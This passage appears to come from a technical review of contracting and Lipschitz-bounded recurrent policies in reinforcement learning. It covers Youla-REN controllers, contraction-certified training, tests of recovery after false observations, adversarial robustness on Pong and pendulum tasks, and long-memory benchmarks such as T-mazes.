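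*React to Surprises* adds three experiments in situations where ordinary training tends to produce unstable loops. In the first, the policy measured two of the environment's three state variables. The cost counted only control effort, with a heavy penalty for commands above a soft limit, and did not reward stability. Always outputting zero would minimise this cost but leave the environment unstable. Over ten seeds, the Youla-RENs achieved a much lower cost than the base controller, and the loop remained stable.

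The second experiment compared Youla-RENs with residual RENs, which received the measurements directly, on a classic linear problem whose optimal controller is very close to being unstable. The Youla-RENs converged smoothly to almost the optimal cost. The residual RENs stayed far from it, and training sometimes produced unstable policies. Two saved versions of a residual policy performed better than the base controller over the training horizon but were unstable in longer runs. A builder who tests a policy only for the length of a training episode could easily miss this instability.

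In the third, a policy had to balance a pole on a cart while measuring only the cart's position. The pole's mass was unknown, between 0.14 and 0.35, and the base controller was designed for a mass of 0.2. The Youla-REN, with a small-gain bound that covered the whole range, stayed stable at every mass tested and performed nearly as well as the best fixed linear controller designed with the mass known. A residual LSTM did well over most of the range, but with a light pole it failed when the run lasted longer than the training episodes.

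This experiment also shows how much freedom a network has when it acts on prediction errors. Barbara and colleagues placed a filter in front of the network so that it could respond more strongly to fast changes than to slow ones. Their filter settings and Lipschitz bounds imply that the Youla network could amplify fast signals by a factor of up to about 3,400. A residual REN with the same kind of guarantee could amplify them by a factor of only about 15, and it performed far worse. Removing the filter or replacing the REN with a linear network also worsened performance.

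Two of the three newer problems are linear, so they do not test cases where contraction can fail. All five experiments are simulations. They measured cost, stability and resistance to continuing attacks, but not how quickly the loop recovers from a single false reading.

### What the builder has to know about the environment

The Youla guarantee requires a base controller that makes the loop contracting with a finite Lipschitz bound. It also requires a contracting observer that would reproduce the environment exactly if it started in the right state and there were no disturbances. In practice this requires an accurate model of the environment, which engineers often have for a motor, an aircraft or a chemical process. Such a model is much harder to get for a policy that acts on camera images or among people, because the observer would have to predict the next image or what the people do.

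An inaccurate model reconnects the actions to the prediction errors. Return to the unstable environment with a growth factor of 1.2, and suppose that the true factor is 1.3 while the observer still uses 1.2. The observer's error now follows

e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + 0.1·x(t)

and x depends on the actions. With the exact model, a network that multiplied the prediction error by any constant left the loop stable. Now a constant above 1.3 makes it unstable. If the network receives the measurement directly, the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.26, so the Youla form still allows five times as much gain. But the builder has to calculate such a limit for every plausible model error, as Barbara and colleagues did for the range of pole masses.

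### Certifying the controlled system itself

Other methods try to prove that the controlled system contracts, without requiring the network itself to contract. *ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks together. One is a policy for a legged robot, trained with the standard algorithm PPO. The other outputs a positive definite matrix M(x) for each state x. This matrix defines a weighted squared distance V = eᵀ·M(x)·e, where e is the difference between the actual and desired states. Training adds a penalty whenever V does not shrink at the required rate.

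The matrix network uses the robot's full state, which only the simulator provides, but it is needed only during training. The policy uses only sensor readings. This method has a practical advantage over the Youla construction because the builder needs a simulator but no observer or stabilising base controller.

In tests, a four-legged robot had to hold a handstand within 0.8 m of its starting point on a moving platform. It also stayed within that distance in winds of up to 9.6 m/s, which it had not encountered in training. The method failed far less often than ordinary PPO, although the paper's figures conflict. Its table reports no failures in 2,500 episodes for the method and a 99% failure rate for PPO, while its text gives rates of 10% and 89%.

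The formal certificate is much weaker than these results. It covers only the region of states that training explored, and it assumes the robot never leaves that region. The theorem also has a sign error. The quantity it has to bound includes the required rate α with a plus sign, but the bound subtracts α, so requiring faster contraction makes the condition easier to satisfy. The unstable system dx/dt = x would pass with α = 3. The theorem as printed therefore does not prove that the loop contracts, though the experiments are evidence that the penalty helps.

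Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025) further object that nobody has shown that optimising PPO's objective with an added contraction penalty yields a contracting policy (*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*). Their method, CARL, is for robots that follow a reference path. It first learns a model of the robot's dynamics, then trains a policy together with a network that outputs the matrix M, from which the policy's reward is computed. They prove that trajectories converge to one another under the optimal policy, and that a suitable discount factor can make this convergence exponential. They tested CARL on simulated systems with up to ten state variables and on wheeled, flying and six-legged robots.

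CARL's policy needs the robot's full state, so it does not address the partial observations that make a recurrent policy necessary. Its convergence proof also applies to the optimal policy, which training may not reach. A Youla-REN keeps its guarantee throughout training, as long as the model and the base controller meet the assumptions, whereas with CARL or ContractionPPO the builder has to check the trained policy.

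## Testing a trained network for forgetting and lost accuracy

A certificate gives an upper bound on how much a false observation can change a policy's actions. The largest change found in testing is a lower bound on the worst case. A builder needs both because the certificate may be too loose to be useful and the tests may have missed the worst perturbation.

### The test procedure

The builder first calculates the certificate from the final weights and every processing step between the sensor and the network. For example, many training programs divide each reading by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.01, the division multiplies L by 100.

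The builder next runs a replay test, which feeds the recorded observations from an ordinary episode to two copies of the policy, with a single observation changed for one copy. Comparing their actions gives the recovery time. The recording has to continue well past the point where the actions first agree, because an error can come back later, as in the delay line. The builder repeats the test with errors of different sizes, at different times and on different sensors, and records both the longest and the average recovery time. A variant starts the two copies in different random hidden states and gives them identical observations, which tests α and K without involving L.

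To test a sustained perturbation, the builder corrupts every observation over a long stretch and then times the recovery from when the errors stop. A constant error isn't always the worst. In the unit h(t+1) = −0.9·h(t) + o(t), readings that are always too high by ε shift the hidden state by only 0.53ε in the long run, because successive contributions partly cancel. Errors that alternate between +ε and −ε build up to a shift of 10ε, which is the upper bound for a rate of 0.9.

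Random errors rarely come close to the worst case, so the builder also searches for it using gradients. Training software can calculate how each entry of the perturbation affects the difference in actions k steps later. The search repeatedly changes the perturbation to increase this difference, shrinking the perturbation whenever it exceeds the permitted size. Running the search for several values of k shows how late an error above τ can still occur.

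Contraction makes this search harder. Miller and Hardt point out that stable networks necessarily have vanishing gradients, meaning the gradient of a late output with respect to an early input shrinks toward zero. If the search takes steps proportional to the gradient, it can stall and make the network look more robust than it is. Using steps of a fixed length avoids this stalling.

The search should cover the true observations too. Take the unit h(t+1) = tanh(0.9·h(t) + o(t)), with the action equal to h and one reading too high by 0.1. For a tolerance of 0.001, the certificate guarantees recovery after 44 steps. The action takes all 44 steps to recover if the true observations are all 0, so the certificate is exact. But it recovers after a single step if they are all 1, because tanh is nearly flat at the resulting inputs. A builder whose recordings contained only strong observations would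 wrongly conclude that the certificate was far too pessimistic.

If a test finds a larger effect than the certificate allows, the code or the certificate is wrong. For example, the builder may have used the rate of the squared distance as the rate of the distance. If the largest effect found is much smaller than the certified one, either the certificate is loose or the search is weak. Searching from more starting points can narrow the gap, but the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which.

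### Replay and the running environment

A replay test holds the observations fixed, so it measures only the network and can miss slow recovery or instability in the running loop. In the loop from the previous section, the environment and the policy each halve their differences at every step. With k = 0.16, the action error after one false reading falls to 1% of its initial size in 7 steps under replay, but takes 38 steps in the running loop. With k = 0.36, the error still takes 7 steps under replay, but grows without limit in the running loop. Barbara and colleagues' counterexample is similar, in that its environment, observer and network all converge when tested separately.

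To test the running loop, the builder needs two copies of the simulator with the same initial state and random numbers. Otherwise ordinary randomness looks like a failure to recover. It makes sense to record the lost reward as well as the difference between the trajectories, because a walking robot might stay half a stride out of step with its unperturbed copy forever and still walk just as well.

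The two tests also help the builder choose a repair. If a policy recovers quickly in replay but not in the running environment, making the network forget faster may not help, and the builder should check the gain or the base controller.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attack that correspond roughly to these tests. The stronger attack chooses a whole sequence of false observations to minimise the total reward. Finding that sequence by gradient descent requires a known, differentiable model of the environment and the reward. The simpler attack maximises the change in the policy's output at each step and ignores what happens afterwards. For a policy without memory, the largest change in output per unit of perturbation is the local Lipschitz constant.

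An attack that maximises only the change in a recurrent policy's current action can miss the most harmful perturbations, which may hardly change that action but corrupt the hidden state. An attacker should instead maximise the change in the actions over the next several steps.

### Attacks on policies without memory

Barbara, Wang and Manchester's policies had no memory, so their tests concern the size of an error, not its duration. In the first task, a motor must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The best policies switch abruptly from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other, so a small error in the measured angle can reverse the commanded torque.

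On a pendulum task, a network with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned a reward of −157 without attacks, compared with −153 for an unconstrained network (closer to zero is better). The unconstrained policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright with a measurement delay of 0.1 seconds, or under attacks of size 0.11 computed through the simulator. The bounded policy still held it upright in both cases, with only minor oscillations under attack. Tighter bounds made policies more robust until the bound reached 3, where performance suffered.

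The second task was the video game Pong, where the policy sees only images. The game isn't differentiable, so Barbara and colleagues used the simpler attack. They compared several ways of building a network with a prescribed bound. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm. The Cayley method makes each matrix preserve lengths. Sandwich layers constrain a matrix together with the activation function that follows it, so individual matrices can have norms above 1. The scores below are average winning margins, with a maximum of 21. The last column gives the Euclidean size of the smallest attack that made the policy lose on average.

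| Network | Certified bound | Largest sensitivity found | Score without attack | Attack needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.78 | −19.4 | Loses anyway |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 24.7 | 1.21 | 9.80 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | Over 200 |
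| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The Sandwich network with a bound of 10 withstood attacks more than ten times as large as the unconstrained network did, and lost only 0.6 points without attacks.

A loose certificate can hurt a network's performance. With spectral normalisation, the certified bound was 10, but the largest sensitivity found was only 2.78. Training had to satisfy the loose bound, which left only networks too smooth to play the game. A large gap between the certified and measured values can therefore mean that a different architecture would be more accurate under the same guarantee. But a small gap doesn't make a network the best choice. The Cayley network came closer to its bound than the Sandwich network did, yet was less accurate and less robust.

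Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee robust play. The spectrally normalised network with a bound of 60 was about 30 times less sensitive than the unconstrained one, but an attack half as large beat it. It was barely winning without an attack, so a few wrong moves were enough to make it lose.

Nie and colleagues obtained similar results in video games with their margin-based policies. When every pixel could be wrong by up to 5 brightness levels out of 255, their policies lost less than 1.7% of their reward, while policies from RADIAL, an earlier robust training method, lost about 18%. In some games, including Freeway and Jumper, their policies also outperformed conventional ones when there was no attack.

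### Attacks on contracting recurrent policies

The most direct test of contracting recurrent policies under observation attack is Barbara and colleagues' experiment with the magnet and the rotary-arm pendulum. It tests the benefit of a tighter Lipschitz bound better than it tests the benefit of contraction itself, because the Youla-RENs and the LSTM also received different inputs. A fairer comparison would give an unconstrained LSTM the same prediction errors that the Youla-RENs received.

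One design choice in that experiment shows that fast forgetting can be a drawback. For the magnet, the researchers chose a slower observer to calculate the prediction errors, so that the errors took longer to die out and the network had more steps to act on them.

The central promise of contracting recurrent networks is a bounded recovery time, but this remains largely untested for policies in a running environment. No one appears to have published an experiment that attacks such a policy, stops the attack and measures how long the policy and its environment take to recover. Yoshihara and colleagues timed recovery after false readings, but in LSTMs that predict water levels and whose predictions don't affect what they observe next.

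### What contraction cost in early sequence models

There is more evidence about lost accuracy, though most of it comes from prediction rather than control. Miller and Hardt trained unconstrained RNNs and LSTMs on four tasks, then retrained the best models under their stability conditions.

| Task | Measure | RNN, unconstrained | RNN, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
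| Next notes in Bach chorales | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in airline queries | F1 score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word, Wikitext-2 | Perplexity (lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character, Penn Treebank | Bits per character (lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

These results are old, and each network had a single recurrent layer and was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, so only the comparisons within a row are still of interest.

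Simple RNNs lost almost no accuracy when constrained to be stable, and on Wikitext-2 the stable network was slightly better. The LSTMs lost accuracy on language. A model with a perplexity of 100 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words, so the rise from 95.7 to 113.2 is equivalent to about 18% more candidates for each word. The stable LSTM still kept about two-thirds of the unconstrained LSTM's advantage over the unconstrained RNN when predicting words, but none of it when predicting characters.

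Miller and Hardt offer two possible explanations for the gap. Their LSTM condition may exclude many networks that are in fact stable, or some tasks may need an unstable network. They favour the first explanation for language, because the unconstrained LSTMs failed the condition but still contracted over 80 to 100 steps on real text. They argue that the gap is illusory in that sense.

Their condition supports this, since it makes the forget gate erase nearly all of a cell's content within 11 steps. Eleven characters are about two words of English, which may be why the loss in accuracy was largest on characters. The unconstrained LSTM also forgot, but took several times as long.

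However, the experiment doesn't settle the main question. An unconstrained network that contracts on real text shows that the task may not require an unstable network, but it doesn't give us a network that is both provably contracting and equally accurate. Retraining with a looser condition, such as the one from Terzi and colleagues, would help distinguish the two explanations. Miller and Hardt also tuned the learning settings for the unconstrained networks and reused them for the stable ones, so the table may overstate how much accuracy is lost by requiring stability.

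Instability did seem to help in one case. Unconstrained networks trained on short excerpts of the chorales predicted better than stable ones, and a single step could enlarge the difference between two of their hidden states by a factor of about 3.5. With longer excerpts, this factor fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared. Exploding gradients are less of a problem over short sequences, so training can make use of unstable networks there.

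### A contracting network on robot data

Andrieu and colleagues tested a contracting network on data from a real service robot. The robot estimates its position by adding up the movements that its wheel and inertial sensors report, so small errors accumulate. The network was trained to correct each reported movement, using correct positions from a laser-based localisation system. Once trained, it uses only the movement sensors and the commands sent to the robot. The recordings cover 27 km and 18 hours in four buildings, with one building reserved for testing.

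The contracting network is a simplified GRU with two layers. At three readings per second, each layer computes

h(t+1) = h(t)/6 + r·q/3

where r is a gate and q is a candidate, as in an ordinary GRU. Training limits the norms of both recurrent weight matrices to 1. The product r·q can then change by at most 1.25 times as much as h, so the contraction rate of the first layer is at most 1/6 + 1.25/3, or 0.583. Any difference between two hidden states in that layer falls below 1% within nine steps, or three seconds. This direct calculation is useful because the paper's own certificate is for continuous time.

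Over five training runs for each model, the contracting network was more accurate than the ordinary GRU, and its results varied much less from run to run. The paper plots the errors as curves but gives no values. Both networks were much more accurate than the raw sensor estimate. The contracting network took three to four times as long to train, mainly because its code was less optimised.

This is encouraging, but the two networks differ in more than contraction. The contracting one has no update gate, and its simpler structure might account for some of the stability in training. The researchers also trained an ordinary GRU with limited weight norms, which tests the effect of the limit but not of the simpler structure.

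The task also did not push the network close to its contraction limit. Andrieu and colleagues compared the certified contraction rate with the rates they measured at 26,888 time steps from validation recordings. In continuous time, the certificate guarantees that differences shrink at least as fast as e^(−1.25t), and the slowest rate measured in the first layer was e^(−2.16t). Without the gate and the candidate, the rate would be e^(−2.5t). The gate and the candidate could have lowered the decay rate by 1.25, but on this data they lowered it by at most 0.34, about a quarter of the allowed reduction.

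The task suits a network with such a short memory because ordinary software outside the network calculates the position by adding up all past movements. No contracting network can store that running sum indefinitely. If a sensor reports one false movement, the network recovers within seconds, but the estimated position can stay wrong for the rest of the drive.

### Networks that contract without a constraint

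Andrieu and colleagues also examined the ordinary GRU after training by starting two copies in different hidden states and giving them the same inputs. In 20 trials, the distance between the copies shrank rapidly, although nothing in the training required it. The researchers suggest that contraction may emerge in well-trained sequence models generally, but a single task is weak evidence for that, especially one that needs so little memory.

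*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports similar behaviour in policies that moved through 10-by-10 mazes, seeing only the 3-by-3 area around them, or played Procgen games from images. Each policy attempted the same maze or level several times in a row and kept its hidden state between attempts, so it could use what it had learned about the layout.

The researchers ran pairs of copies of each network with a tiny difference between them and averaged the exponential rate at which the difference grew or shrank over 1,000 steps. They tested a GRU in the mazes, and a GRU and a Mamba network in the game Jumper. The differences consistently shrank in all three trained networks but grew in untrained networks with random weights.

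According to the paper, repetition stabilises the policy. Once a policy has found a good route, every attempt produces nearly the same observations, and this regular input pulls the hidden state into a repeating cycle. This may also help explain why Young and Pugeault found the opposite in trained walking robots, which aren't repeatedly sent back to the same starting point.

In Bossfight and Bigfish, the two exceptions mentioned earlier, random disturbances to the hidden state could cause long excursions. The paper attributes this to a lack of repetition. Both games are full of moving enemies, projectiles or fish, so the policy has to keep reacting and its observations don't repeat. Even there, the hidden state partly settled again in some levels. It is unclear from the paper whether the disturbed copy kept receiving the recorded observations or received the ones its own actions produced.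 If it received the recorded ones, the network itself is slow to forget. Otherwise, the game may be keeping the two copies apart by giving them different observations. A replay test could show whether the network or the game is responsible.

The paper also examines a GRU's dynamics at 50 points along one cycle in a maze. At every point, the eigenvalues of the local linear approximation had negative real parts. This doesn't prove contraction, because differences can still grow when the matrix changes along the cycle, as they do with the two alternating matrices in the discussion of Mamba. The check also left out the observations. Andrieu and colleagues used a safer test, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix's symmetric part, which limits how fast any distance can grow.

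Another experiment in the paper suggests that the trained policies don't contract from every hidden state. The researchers started a network in 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly replayed the observations from one recorded episode. They kept only the cycles in which the network chose the recorded actions, since the same observations could also lead to stable cycles with other actions. Two stable cycles under identical observations would be a form of multistability. Builders can look for multistability by running the same procedure and keeping every cycle.

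### Why observed convergence is no guarantee against an adversary

If trained networks often converge without a constraint, adding one may not be worth the trouble. Testing a network on random disturbances puts a limit on how often it fails to recover. If it recovers in all of 20 independent trials, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such disturbances would prevent recovery. If it recovers in all of 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1%. These limits don't apply to disturbances chosen by an adversary, because they aren't random.

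Random noise in a large hidden state spreads over many directions, so it pushes only slightly in any one of them. Suppose a network has 256 hidden-state entries and forgets every disturbance except in one direction, where a push of more than 0.5 flips a latch. A random disturbance of length 1 typically pushes about 0.06 in that direction, so even millions of random trials would almost certainly miss the latch. An attacker who knows the weights can look for observations that push the hidden state in that direction, over several steps if necessary.

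In the maze policies, a small set of directions in the hidden state carries what the policy has learned about the maze. When the researchers set these directions to values from a successful run and randomised all the others, the policy typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised only those directions, the advantage disappeared. Most random noise therefore does little harm, but a disturbance aimed at these few directions can cause about 200 steps of renewed exploration.

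Convergence on ordinary data may also depend on that data. Miller and Hardt cite an earlier study in which LSTM states converged after about 70 steps, but only on sequences from the data set. After an attack, the network recovers under true observations, but it starts from whatever hidden state the attacker has reached. In a running environment, even the true observations may be unfamiliar by then.

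An unsuccessful gradient search also doesn't prove that no harmful perturbation exists. For example, when Jaeger's unit is at its upper resting point with zero observations, a small false reading changes the state 20 steps later by about 10⁻¹⁶ times the reading's size. A search that starts from small perturbations therefore has almost no gradient to follow, and its results suggest near-perfect forgetting. Yet a single reading of −1.93 flips the unit permanently. A search is more likely to find such thresholds if it starts from large perturbations as well as small ones, and first maximises the change in the hidden state after only a few steps. With many sensors and time steps, no search can try every combination, and only a certificate covers those it misses.

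## Tasks that need long memory

The earlier experiments with aircraft, water tanks and a service robot suited networks that forget quickly. In other tasks, the right action depends on one observation made hundreds or thousands of steps earlier. How badly this conflicts with contraction depends on what the builder knows about the delay.

A contracting policy with a continuous readout can handle bounded delays, with some trade-offs, but it cannot hold an instruction that applies indefinitely. A bounded delay may be known exactly, as when a part on a conveyor belt reaches the sorting arm 1,000 steps after it passes the camera. It may also be unknown, as when a robot reads a sign at the start of a corridor whose length is known only to be at most 1,000 steps. An instruction to stay out of a certain room has no such bound if it applies until someone withdraws it.

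### The rate that a delay requires

The 1,000-step delay line from earlier suits the conveyor belt because each false reading causes only one wrong sorting decision. A single decaying unit would mix up the parts, because new ones keep arriving before the arm has sorted the old ones.

A decaying unit h(t+1) = α·h(t) + o(t) is enough to remember a single cue, even when the delay is unknown. Suppose the cue at the corridor entrance is +1 for left and −1 for right. The policy needs only the sign of h, which is the same after 10 steps as after 1,000. To keep at least half of the cue for N steps, α must be at least 0.5^(1/N). The middle columns below use the constants of the running example (L·ε = 0.1, G = 2 and a tolerance of 0.01).

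| Steps to remember | Rate needed | Recovery after one wrong observation | Ceiling on output error, every observation wrong | Constant sensor error that cancels the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9931 | 433 steps | 29 | 1/145 of the cue |
| 1,000 | 0.99931 | 4,322 steps | 289 | 1/1,443 of the cue |
| 10,000 | 0.999931 | 43,220 steps | 2,885 | 1/14,427 of the cue |

At 50 actions per second, the recovery times are about 9 seconds, 86 seconds and 14 minutes.

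The last column comes from adding up the errors along the corridor. After N steps, the cue has shrunk to 0.5, and a constant error of ε in each of the N readings has added ε·0.5/(1 − α), so the two cancel when ε equals 1 − α. A constant sensor error of 0.1% of the cue's size can therefore reverse the turn at the end of a 1,000-step corridor.

Independent noise does less damage. Noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the cue reverses the decision in about 1.6% of 1,000-step corridors and about a quarter of 10,000-step ones. Setting small readings to zero before they reach the unit prevents both problems, as long as no error is as large as a cue.

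### The T-maze

The standard test of this kind of memory is the T-maze, which Bram Bakker introduced to reinforcement learning in 2001. Like the earlier corridor example, it has a cue at the start that determines the correct turn at the far end. A policy without memory can only guess, so it turns correctly half the time.

The corridor's length determines how much we can infer about contraction from a result. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes a 10-step corridor. A contracting unit needs a rate of only 0.933 to keep half of the cue that long, and in the running example it recovers from a false reading within 44 steps. A policy could therefore solve this maze and still forget quickly. Keeping half of the cue through a 200-step corridor raises the recovery time to the 865 steps calculated earlier.

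### Cells built to hold a bit

Some researchers have dealt with long delays by giving up contraction on purpose. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, modified the GRU so that each unit can act as a latch. Their bistable recurrent cell (BRC) computes

h(t+1) = c·h(t) + (1 − c)·tanh(U·o(t) + a·h(t))

The gate c lies between 0 and 1 and sets how slowly the state changes. The feedback strength a lies between 0 and 2, whereas the corresponding gate in a GRU cannot exceed 1. Both c and a depend on the current observation and on the unit's own state.

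With no input and fixed gates, the slope of this update at h = 0 is c + (1 − c)·a, which exceeds 1 exactly when a does, so the state returns to zero for a up to 1. For a above 1, the cell has two stable states (at about ±0.86 when a = 1.5), like Jaeger's unit, which is the limiting case with c = 0 and a = 2. Because a changes with the observation, a trained cell can turn its latch on when there is something to store and off afterwards.

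In the plain BRC, a unit's state affects no other unit in its layer. In a second version, the nBRC, each unit's gates depend on the states of all units in the layer. Vecoven and colleagues compared both with GRUs and LSTMs on three memory tasks, none of which involved control. In the first task, a network received a sequence of random numbers and had to output the first number at the end. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of about 1.

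| Sequence length | BRC | nBRC | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.992 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.674 | 0.999 |
| 600 | 0.158 | 0.0005 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

These are averages over three runs with 30,000 training steps each. The BRC's result at 600 steps varied a great deal between runs.

In the second task, the network had to reproduce five marked numbers from a noisy sequence of 400. When the marks could appear anywhere, all four networks had errors below 0.002. When none appeared in the last 200 steps, the GRU and the LSTM did no better than guessing, while the bistable cells still had errors below 0.004. The third task was to recognise handwritten digits shown one pixel at a time. The GRU had the best accuracy at 98.8%. With 300 blank steps added at the end, its accuracy fell to 10.8%, about chance for ten digits,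 while the BRC reached 97.6%.

The GRU could evidently remember for hundreds of steps, but it needed some examples with short delays to learn to do so. It handled the sequences with marks anywhere well, and these include some with only early marks. Vecoven and colleagues also trained networks on 600-step sequences containing a single nonzero number at a random position. After this training, the GRU's error was only about 0.04, even though it often had to remember for hundreds of steps. If a contracting network fails on a long delay, a builder should therefore try training it on a mixture of delays before blaming contraction.

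A trained BRC network used its gates to retain what it had stored. When a marked number arrived, the average c in the third layer dropped sharply, which let the number enter the layer's state. Afterwards c settled at a higher level than before, which made the layer less sensitive to noise. More units in the second and third layers also became bistable.

### Does learning wait for multistability?

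In *Warming Up Recurrent Neural Networks to Maximise Reachable Multistability Greatly Improves Learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) measured how many stable states ordinary networks acquire during training. They took hidden states from different training sequences, ran the network from each one for 2,000 steps on the same constant input, and counted the distinct end states. They treated two states as the same if they were within 0.0001 of each other.

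Most conventional networks started with a single stable state. On a 200-step version of the marked-numbers task, the error of GRUs and of a simpler gated network began to fall only when the number of stable states rose above one. Of three LSTMs with an initialisation designed for long memory, only the one whose number of stable states rose and stayed high learned the task well. On a 200-step T-maze, the rewards of GRU policies rose and fell with the number of stable states.

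To test for a causal effect, Lambrechts and colleagues used 100 gradient steps, which they call a warm-up, to increase the number of stable states before training. On the task of repeating the first number, conventional networks had average errors above 0.5 after 50 passes through the data, while warmed-up networks had errors below 0.001, even at 600 steps. In T-mazes, the benefit grew with corridor length. At 200 steps, all the warmed-up networks found the best policy before any conventional network did, except for the LSTM with the long-memory initialisation.

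This is strong evidence that a network which starts out forgetting quickly has trouble learning to remember, but weaker evidence that the network needs permanent memory, because the count cannot distinguish a permanent difference from one that shrinks slowly. For example, if a contracting unit loses half of a cue every 200 steps, a difference of 1 between two copies shrinks to about 0.001 after 2,000 steps. That is still ten times the tolerance, so the procedure counts two stable states where there is only one. The procedure treats any difference that takes more than about 150 steps to halve as permanent.

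The T-maze measurement is more convincing because the researchers let the states settle for 10,000 steps. A fading difference would be mistaken for a permanent one only if it took more than about 750 steps to halve, far longer than the maze requires. But the experiment shows only a correlation. The researchers did not start a contracting network with slow eigenvalues, which would have tested whether slowness alone is enough.

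The warm-up did not help with digit recognition when the pixels came in a scrambled order, and it made GRUs and LSTMs less accurate on that task. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of values a network can represent with stable states alone.

### Decaying memories on newer benchmarks

Results from 2025 and 2026 show that fading memories can compete with ordinary gated networks in many partially observable tasks. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained policies with seven kinds of memory on ten simple video games. The Linear Recurrent Unit, whose hidden state follows a stable linear update, had the highest overall return. The scores below, out of a maximum of 1, are from versions of the games that hide part of the state.

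| Game | What the policy has to remember | Linear Recurrent Unit | GRU | Transformer | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountRecall, easy | How often each card has appeared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| MineSweeper, easy | The tiles it has uncovered | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Navigator, hard | A map shown only at the first step | 0.40 | 0.38 | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| NoisyPole, hard | Positions, which it gets by adding up speeds | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

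The linear unit matched the GRU in every row. NoisyPole is the most surprising case, because the policy has to keep a running sum, which no contracting network can do indefinitely. A slow enough decay is apparently sufficient for an episode of limited length. Navigator is the closest to a T-maze, and neither network did well on it. The linear unit scored 0.94 when the map stayed visible, but only 0.44 and 0.32 on the easy and medium levels with the map hidden. Five human players averaged 0.94 on those two levels.

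Wang and colleagues warn that other settings could change the ranking. Their transformer was also at a disadvantage in games that need a long memory, because it carried no state from one stretch of training data to the next.

The researchers also tested the effect of a corrupted observation by recording episodes, adding noise to one image, and comparing the policy's later evaluations of its actions. With the Linear Recurrent Unit on a pole-balancing game, a corrupted image could still change the chosen action 50 and 100 steps later. This can happen even when the update is stable, because a component with an eigenvalue of 0.999 keeps about 90% of an error after 100 steps.

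Some of this memory was unnecessary. When the current image showed the full state, earlier images should have had no influence, yet images from the first two-thirds of an episode still affected the value estimates of every kind of network. A faster prescribed rate would probably have made these policies more robust with little downside, though the study did not test this.

#### Replacing an old cue

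Remembering a cue is harder when later cues replace it. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) chained several T-mazes, with a new cue at the start of each corridor. They compared an LSTM with Fast and Forgetful Memory, which stores the past as a set of exponentially decaying traces. An episode succeeds only if every turn is correct. In the cases below, corridors were either all 10 steps long or of random length up to 10 steps.

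| Corridors | Length | LSTM | Decaying traces | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 10 | Fixed | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 3 | Random | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Random | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decaying traces worked with an unknown delay and with repeated cues, but not with both together. The decaying unit from the start of this section suggests why. Suppose a cue arrives every s steps and all the earlier cues pointed the opposite way from the newest one. Relative to the newest cue, the remains of the earlier ones add up to α^s + α^(2s) + …, which equals α^s/(1 − α^s). The newest cue outweighs them only if this sum is below 1, so the unit has to lose more than half of each cue before the next one arrives.

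With a fixed spacing of 10 steps, α = 0.9 satisfies this and keeps 35% of a cue until the turn. But if two cues can be 2 steps apart, α has to be below 0.71, and then at most 3% of a cue is left after 10 steps. The actual memory has many traces with different rates and a trained readout, so this calculation doesn't prove that the memory had to fail.

An LSTM avoids the dilemma by closing its forget gate when a new cue appears. A contracting network can do this too, if its gate depends only on the observation:

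h(t+1) = (1 − z(o))·h(t) + z(o)·q(o)

If z is 1 when the observation contains a cue and 0.0007 otherwise, the unit contracts at every step with a rate of 0.9993, but each new cue erases the old one immediately. A false cue lasts only until the next true one, which may come long before the guaranteed recovery time. The MinGRU, one of the networks Wang and colleagues tested, has this form. It scored only 0.09 on the hard Navigator game, so having the right form does not ensure that a network will learn to use it well.

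A comparison by Shchendrigin and colleagues also supports the importance of gates. A plain recurrent network without gates solved only some of the chained mazes with fixed corridors, a GRU solved more, and the LSTM adapted best to new corridor lengths. None of their policies solved a harder task in which the agent had to track all of the coloured cubes as they kept moving.

#### Which of these memories contract

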